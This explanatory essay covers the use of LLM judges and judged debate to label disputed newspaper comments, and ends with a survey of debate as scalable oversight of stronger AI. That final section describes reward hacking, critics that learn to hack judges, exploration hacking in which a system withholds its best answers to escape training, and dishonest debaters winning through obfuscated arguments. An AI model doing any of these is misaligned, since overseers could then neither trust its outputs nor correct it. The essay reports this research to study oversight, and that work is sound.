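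The same thing happens if a judge labels the funfair comment hateful because it considers a hint of theft enough. The judge has made the policy stricter than its text without any editor deciding that it should be, even though the label looks like a simple application of the policy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among models could make this worse, because a unanimous panel makes one defensible reading look like the only one.

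Moderators and teachers still have to decide, because a comment is either visible or not and a student needs a grade. Refusing to label the comment is also a choice of values, since it leaves the comment up and puts the commenter's freedom to speak ahead of the family's protection from insult. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful. A debate at least gives an editor a transcript of the competing reasons.

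This reply justifies making a decision, but a debate transcript only partly answers the objection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that when institutions settle a term's meaning, they usually have traceable reasoning, identifiable authors and a way to appeal. The transcript supplies some of the reasoning, but the newspaper still has to name an editor responsible for the decision and give the commenter a way to challenge it.

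The transcript may not show what decided the case, as when Courtroom-LLM's judge cited the precedents and ignored both speeches. The newspaper should therefore require the judge to state which reading it adopted and what the label would be under the other one. The verdict could be, for example, "hateful if a hint of theft is enough; otherwise acceptable". The editor can then see that the policy needs a rule on whether hints count.

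### Four patterns of disagreement

Wawer and Chudziak propose choosing cases for human review by looking at the judges' reasons as well as their votes. In their hate-speech test, five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano, each given different instructions, justified every decision, and a program averaged the cosine similarity between each pair of justifications. The program counted the votes as agreeing if at least four of the five matched, and the reasons as similar if the average was at least 0.72, a threshold chosen on 200 separate comments.

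The table shows how the 1,000 hate-speech comments divided. Human disagreement is the spread of the annotators' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pattern | Reasons | Votes | Comments | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | Different | 5–0 or 4–1 | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent agreement | Similar | 5–0 or 4–1 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | 3–2 | 635 | 0.73 |
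| Convergent disagreement | Similar | 3–2 | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about comments where the copies gave similar reasons but split on the label, and least where the copies reached the same label for different reasons.

Wawer and Chudziak then tested how well these patterns identify the quarter of comments that divided people most. They report an AUROC of 0.72 and an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.66 and 0.50 for the spread of the votes alone. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen high-disagreement comment above a randomly chosen other comment, so 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.56.

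The improvement is useful because the votes alone flag too many comments. The copies split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments, but only about 250 belonged to the high-disagreement quarter. Sending every split to an editor would give an F1 of at most 0.49, even if the splits included all 250. If the score of 0.59 comes from sending only the 127 convergent disagreements, about 111 of them belonged to that quarter. The editor would then review few comments unnecessarily but would miss about 139 of the most divisive ones, more than half.

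The results were similar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet (F1 of 0.57) and MiniMax M3 (0.58). But when all five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano had the same instructions, F1 fell to 0.50 and the advantage over a simpler measure of similarity disappeared. So a newspaper that reruns one judge five times can't expect this benefit.

The patterns also can't show why people disagree. Annotators may weigh free expression and harm differently, or imagine different targets when a comment mentions only "these people". Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge this limit. They also haven't tested whether the method helps professional moderators make better decisions.

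Divergent disagreements seem better suited to a debate, where an advocate could point out what the other side overlooked, and convergent ones to a person. No published test shows that debates settle divergent disagreements more often, so the newspaper should try a few dozen of the 635 in this sample before debating them all.

### Starting a debate only when it may help

D3's stopping rule saves calls by ending debates early, but a system can save more by not starting them. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) has one model answer first and measures its confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. When these probabilities aren't available, the model is asked for a confidence score instead. If confidence is above a threshold, the first answer stands. Otherwise, two more models answer, all three revise after seeing one another's answers and confidence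 scores, and a vote or a judge decides. A full discussion followed by a vote takes six calls.

Eo and colleagues tested five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen 2.5 72B, on two collections of reasoning questions. These are averages over the five models, using the version that ends in a vote:

| Method | MuSR accuracy | Calls | StrategyQA accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.8% | 1 | 75.1% | 1 |
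| Vote of nine runs | 53.1% | 9 | 74.8% | 9 |
| Discuss every question | 53.3% | 6 | 76.0% | 6 |
| Discuss when confidence is low | 54.7% | 1.4 | 76.1% | 2.3 |

Selective discussion matched or beat full discussion with far fewer calls, but discussion can't explain all of the gain. On MuSR, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls per question, which means it discussed at most four of the 756 questions. Yet it got about 11 more right than the single-answer baseline. Its first answers must have been better than the baseline's, perhaps because the prompt was different. With Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, discussing every question and discussing none both scored 70.74%. Selective discussion scored 71.18%, which is one more correct answer out of 229.

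Confidence is also an unreliable trigger, because models are often confident when they are wrong. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, instead make the model argue briefly against its own first answer. A small classifier then examines 41 features of the response, including hedging words and signs of contrast, along with the model's stated confidence. It starts a debate if the answer looks doubtful. They trained the classifier on two collections of questions and tested it on six others, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last three collections in the table contain questions about images.

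| Collection | One answer | Vote of five | Debate all | iMAD | Share iMAD debated | Tokens, debate all | Tokens, iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 13.5% | 4,034 | 1,300 |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3,348 | 1,010 |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 21.9% | 3,446 | 1,025 |
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 4.4% | 7,803 | 2,601 |
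| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 7.2% | 8,796 | 3,489 |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 6,777 | 2,893 |

Results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, show that a trigger can save tokens without losing accuracy. Debating every question corrected 11.9% of answers and turned 6.6% from right to wrong. iMAD, which skipped most debates, corrected 7.1% and turned 1.7% from right to wrong. It therefore missed corrections on 4.8% of questions but avoided new errors on 4.9%.

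The biggest gain was 13.5 points on the school maths problems in GSM8K, but it is less convincing because the baseline is suspiciously low. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.3% correctly, while in Yang and colleagues' test the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B exceeded 92% on school maths by majority vote. A limit of 512 tokens per response may have cut off some of Gemini's answers.

The two studies also got different results from debate itself. Both tested a published method in which models argue opposing positions. In Fan and colleagues' test, it beat a five-run vote on all six collections. In Eo and colleagues' test, it did worse than a single answer with every model, and GPT-4o-mini's score on MuSR fell from 55.8% to 43.2%. A good rule for triggering debate limits the damage from a bad debate procedure, but it doesn't improve the procedure.

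*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a more recent system that also uses token probabilities to decide when to move from one model to several. All these tests used questions with known answers. When people disagree about a comment, the same trigger could start a debate that has no correct outcome.

### What 10,000 comments would cost

Suppose the newspaper receives 10,000 comments, 8% of them contested, and each debate takes six calls: one to shortlist the labels, four for speeches and one for the verdict. Debating every comment takes 60,000 calls. Debating only the 800 contested comments takes 4,800, but the newspaper has to identify them first.

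| How the newspaper finds contested comments | First-pass calls | Debate calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It debates everything | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| One judge, with a trigger like iMAD's | 10,000 | 4,800 | 14,800 |
| Three judges | 30,000 | 4,800 | 34,800 |
| Five judges with different perspectives | 50,000 | 4,800 | 54,800 |

Finding the contested comments can take many more calls than debating them. If the newspaper runs a five-judge panel only to decide what to debate, it saves less than 9% of the calls. If it already runs the panel for other reasons, the debates add only 4,800 calls. It can then debate the comments with narrow votes, which Shu's results suggest is sensible because the majority was right much less often on 4–3 splits.

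The table assumes that the trigger flags every contested comment and no others. A trigger that catches 70% of contested comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would start 1,020 debates, 560 over contested comments and 460 over others. The total for a single judge would rise to 16,120 calls, and 240 contested comments would get no debate. Judging a transcript also costs more per call than judging a comment, because the judge processes more text.

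If the usual vote is right on 65% of the 800 contested comments and a debate is right on 70%, debating all of them produces 40 more correct labels, at 120 calls per additional correct label. Debating the 9,200 clear comments as well could easily cancel this gain. If those debates changed a net 1% of the clear comments' labels from right to wrong, the newspaper would lose 92 correct labels, more than the 40 it gained from the contested comments.

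These figures apply only to comments that have a correct label. The newspaper should budget editors' time for the rest. In Wawer and Chudziak's sample, convergent disagreements made up a sixth of the splits. At that rate, editors would handle about 133 of the 800 comments, which would take just under seven hours at three minutes each.

### What a person should do with the case

An editor who rules only on the funfair comment adds one more opinion. The ruling is more useful if the editors agree on how to treat hints of crime and write that into the policy, with the comment as an example. A judge can then settle the next such dispute by looking up the rule.

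Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system that finds these gaps by labeling each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the label changes with the wording, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. The newspaper would have to decide in advance whether such a comment stays visible during the review, and it could tell the commenter that this decision is temporary.

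Some cases don't need a single answer. A researcher counting hateful comments can record that annotators split 60/40 on a comment, then check whether the study's conclusion depends on how such comments are counted.

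## How does this relate to debate as a way to oversee stronger AI?

The newspaper's judge can read the whole comment, article and policy, and could choose a label without any advocates. Judged debate comes from research on a harder situation, in which the judge can't tell a good answer from a bad one without help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The general problem of how a weaker supervisor can judge a stronger AI system's work is called scalable oversight.

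### The 2018 proposal

Two AI systems receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, in a zero-sum contest. The verdicts are used to train the systems, which debate copies of themselves and become more likely to repeat the behaviour that wins.

Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A liar has to keep every part of a false account consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one fault that the judge can check. If this is right, training AI systems to win debates will also teach them to be honest.

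This hope depends on debaters choosing their own positions. Wells, Velja and colleagues point out in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026) that assigning positions breaks the original proposal's principle that nobody has to lie. The newspaper deliberately assigns positions so that its judge reads an argument for each label. The judge may still find the true side easier to believe, but the advocates can't switch to it.

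Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They treat the judge as a computer with limited time. By checking an answer and the evidence for it, this judge can handle the problems in a class called NP. An example is whether a giant sudoku has a solution, because a completed grid proves that it does. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. It contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes.

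Many questions about who wins a game belong to PSPACE. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win within 20 turns, counting both players' turns. One win for White doesn't prove the claim, because Black could have played differently. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 30²⁰ (about 3.5 × 10²⁹) possible sequences. In a debate, one side plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge checks only the 20 moves they make. If both sides play perfectly, White wins that game exactly when the claim is true.

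The judge can take this shortcut because each player picks the test that is hardest for the opponent. But the players must play perfectly, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the 2018 model gives them unlimited computing power. The result also applies only to questions that have a correct answer.

The first experiment used images instead of language. Two agents competed to convince a judge, a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents saw the whole digit, so they had information that the judge lacked.

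### Four differences from settling a label

| | Overseeing a stronger AI | Settling the newspaper's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the judge weaker than the debaters? | Yes, by design | Not necessarily, since one model can fill every role |
| Does the verdict train the debaters? | Yes | No |
| Is there a true answer? | The theory assumes so | Only for some comments |
| What does a wrong verdict cost? | It rewards a capable system for a bad answer | One comment wrongly stays up or comes down |

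The second and fourth rows interact. In training, one random wrong verdict does little harm, because thousands of other verdicts outweigh it. A repeated error is much worse, because the debaters can learn to exploit it. At the newspaper, every wrong label harms a commenter or a target, but the advocates learn nothing from it. The newspaper therefore needs a judge with good average accuracy on the comments it receives, whereas a developer needs one that stays accurate while a capable system searches for its weaknesses.

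### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The early experiments with language models made the judge weak by withholding information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave debaters a science-fiction story and a comprehension question with two possible answers. The judge saw the arguments but not the story. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote sixteen versions of each argument and used the best one. Debate helped weaker models judge the answers, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. People judged better than models in every format tested.

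Later in 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton tried tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these tasks was little better than letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

The newspaper's usual case resembles the second experiment, because its judge reads everything the advocates read. But sometimes the relevant evidence is too long for the judge to read. The commenter may have posted 4,000 comments over ten years, and some of them might show whether "they" usually means Travellers in that person's comments. Two advocates could search that history and quote from it, as the debaters quoted from the story. The positive results with hidden texts are more relevant here than the second experiment, especially if a program confirms that each quotation is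 real.

### People improved more than models did

In Carro and colleagues' debates about science and technology, the debaters had more expertise than the judges but no text that the judges couldn't see. Their paper, which the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted in 2026, covers 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by LLM judges. Before and after reading, each judge picked one of two opposing statements on topics such as 1970s American policy on supersonic aircraft.

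The 507 people were divided among five conditions. In the plain debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right afterwards. With a lone consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain after debate is statistically significant, but the group began below chance and didn't finish far above it. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 were right. The debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it may not have made these readers good judges.

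Combining people's answers worked better. Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the voter's stated confidence, which raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. An ordinary majority vote reached 62.5%, a difference of only two groups out of what appear to be 72. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Human judges were more often right when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion conditions, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading, while the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time. It could therefore be useful for an editor who reads a transcript to record a confidence score, although the model judge's confidence scores in *AgenticSimLaw* didn't track its accuracy.

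Results for LLM judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model to improve significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Reading the debates lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance. Weighted voting didn't significantly change the accuracy of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with planted beliefs, which went from 52.5% to 55.3% with three judges and from 63.1% to 62.1% with seven.

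Most of these models were still more accurate than the people. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate could help them less. The gap in expertise between judge and debaters was also much larger for the people than for the models. The experiment therefore shows that these people gained more from the arguments, but not that people are better at judging them.

Models may also have gained little because reading both sides can push a model further toward what it already believes. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to hold a true belief, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those told to hold a false one. Misinformed copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

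Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This part also applies to labeling. It is harder to talk a judge out of its first reading of "they" than to show it a line it missed, so the newspaper may do better to send a dispute over that reading to an editor.

### Debaters who may change their minds

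*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, replaces the contest with collaboration. Two strong models, called consultants, answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and names the crux, the step or premise their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weak judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

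The two pairs of consultants were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The test set was 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant was right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge with no help | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never see each other's answers | 57.0% |
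| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant alone | 64.6% |

Two models that disagree are a tied panel of two, so these figures help show whether a debate can break a tie. The researchers used the answer key to remove questions that both consultants got wrong, which makes the test easier than a real tie. Even so, judges who read a standard debate were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss between the two answers. On the hardest collection, Humanity's Last Exam, they were right only 33% to 44% of the time, so the wrong side was usually more convincing.

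Disagreement resolution did better largely because it left the judge little to decide. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the consultants reached agreement on about 98% of questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy therefore depends on which consultant changes its answer. When GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, the consultant that was right often adopted the other's wrong answer. Disagreement resolution scored 38%, compared with 57% when the judge read two independent answers.

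The benefit was also confined to weaker judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judge on each collection gained 6.3 points from disagreement resolution over debate, but the two stronger ones lost 3.7 and 2.8 points. A newspaper whose judge is as capable as its advocates has little reason to expect a gain. Trusting the better model would have beaten every other method here, but a newspaper needs enough labelled comments to know which model is better.

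The newspaper can still usefully borrow the step of naming the crux, which is similar to AgentAuditor's focus on the point of disagreement. It can ask both advocates to state the crux without asking them to agree. If they agree anyway, the newspaper shouldn't treat that as proof, because judges who discuss a case without advocates also converge on wrong answers.

### What happens when the verdict trains the debaters

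The point of the 2018 proposal was for debaters to learn from the judge's verdicts, but the debaters in these experiments never did. Arnesen, Rein and Michael gave the first evidence that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Like Khan and colleagues, they used stories hidden from the judge.

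A model trained against a judge may learn to score better without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a debate opponent reduces this risk. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) means training one model on another model's scores.

A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the solver model also acted as a critic that objected to the solution before the vote and received a reward of 1 − r. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

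Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

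The two-point gain is modest, but sustaining it matters more than its size, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. However, some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower training, since the debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

In trial runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the debates balanced. Kenton and colleagues think that without such a limit, debate training will probably teach the debaters to exploit the judge. They also warn that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

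Word limits are useful for the newspaper too, since untrained LLM judges also tend to favour longer answers. The other lesson from the critic applies only if the newspaper starts training its own. The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded for rejections. If the newspaper fine-tunes its critic on past wins, it should expect the critic to start ignoring an instruction to be honest in the same way.

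In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic to classify solutions itself, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So if the newspaper has thousands of reliable past rulings, it should probably train the judge on them before it trains an advocate.

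Rebuttals, in which the solver answers the critic, helped only when the judge was poor. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, rebuttals kept it more accurate and made the solver better. Rebuttals did not help with the ordinary judge, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found without training.

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to solve competition maths problems and criticise solutions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy improved more than it did without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic learned that harsh objections worked even when they were baseless. The critic also spoke last in both versions of their debate. These results come from one random seed, so another run might look different.

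A developer could accept that outcome because it would deploy the solver without the debate, but the newspaper couldn't, because it uses the judge's verdict. So a rise in a trained solver's accuracy isn't evidence that the judge's labels have improved.

Researchers still disagree about whether the critic has to learn. In Gould, Martin and colleagues' *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the solver wrote up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming problems and kept the one that did best with the judge, as a low-compute substitute for training. Without a critic, this selection favoured convincing but wrong programs. Adding a critic removed the effect, and optimising the critic as well did not help significantly. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in early trials that a critic that never learned was no better than no critic.

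### Errors a debater can look for

A debater may be able to exploit even a judge that is right 99% of the time. Suppose the debater can steer the argument toward any of 100 questions, and the judge's errors on them are independent. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the debater can recognise a question the judge gets wrong, it can build its case on it.

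Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries with varied members might reduce the risk. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. As with majority voting, repeating the question removes only the random errors.

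Carro and colleagues' panels give the jury idea limited support. Discussion helped only panels made up of different models, and those panels also had varied personas, so either difference could explain the gain. Voudouris and colleagues worry about debaters that search for a judge's weak points, but the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study argued fixed statements and never did this.

The newspaper's advocates don't learn to search for the judge's weak points either, but its commenters might. Someone who wants to insult the funfair family can keep rewording a comment until it stays up. The newspaper should test its judge on deliberate evasions as well as ordinary comments, because the judge may be less accurate on evasions than it was on last year's comments.

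### Arguments too long to check

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes OpenAI's early experiments with people, in which an honest debater defended the correct answer and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the dishonest debater could sometimes win through ambiguous language or obfuscation.

Obfuscation is a particular danger in recursive debate, where the debaters break a hard claim into simpler ones until the judge can check one directly. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step. If it picks a step at random for the judge to check, it has one chance in 1,000 of exposing the error. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true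 conclusions need one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For some problems, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already removed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its game, the side with the correct answer should win more often even under a time limit. But natural ways of making such debates recursive bring back obfuscated arguments.

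The same researchers proposed a remedy in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. No single estimate is far wrong, so the prover has little to challenge. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps and they are independent, its probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. But if each estimate were 99.99%, the conclusion would have a probability of about 90%, and nobody could easily tell which figure was right. The method is safer for conclusions that don't depend on such small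 differences.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, which UK AISI lists as an open problem. Another weakness is that the original guarantee only promises that some reply beats each dishonest strategy, and finding that reply may require knowing the strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol, published in October, in which the honest side can follow fixed instructions. A debater who follows them can always win when defending a true claim. When opposing a false claim, the debater wins with overwhelming probability by leading the human judge to a flawed smaller claim.

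These proofs are about idealised debaters. The 2024 experiments used methods close to the original debate, and UK AISI lists testing the newer methods as future work. The newspaper doesn't need the newer methods, because a few short speeches about a one-line comment leave little room to hide a false step, and a judge can check every factual claim in them. An advocate could still hide a false step by citing 60 past rulings at once, which is another reason to limit length.

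### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system slightly more capable than people, which a company would use internally to automate AI research. The argument is that debate can train the system to be honest enough for that job.

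The outline assumes a low-stakes setting, in which a few mistakes are acceptable and training continues during use so that the company can correct the system as errors appear. Security around the system has to be good enough to keep any single mistake from being disastrous.

It also assumes that the debaters try the strategies that training is meant to reward. A system could instead hold back its best answers so that training never reinforces them, which is known as exploration hacking. The verdicts alone might not reveal this, because a judge can only compare the arguments it receives. UK AISI lists exploration hacking and systematic human error among the unsolved problems in debate research.

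The newspaper meets the low-stakes condition more easily than an AI company does. An editor can restore a wrongly removed comment the next morning, although an insult left up overnight has already reached readers. The newspaper also doesn't need a guarantee about exploration, because nobody is training its advocates. It does need a routine for finding and reversing bad verdicts, such as appeals and a weekly sample of debated comments for an editor to check.

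The most troublesome assumption is that better judging leads toward a true answer. Kenton and colleagues tested mathematics, and warn that on subjective tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments. All of these experiments scored their judges against an answer key, so the results are relevant to disputes about what the article reports but not to disputes about what "demeans" covers.
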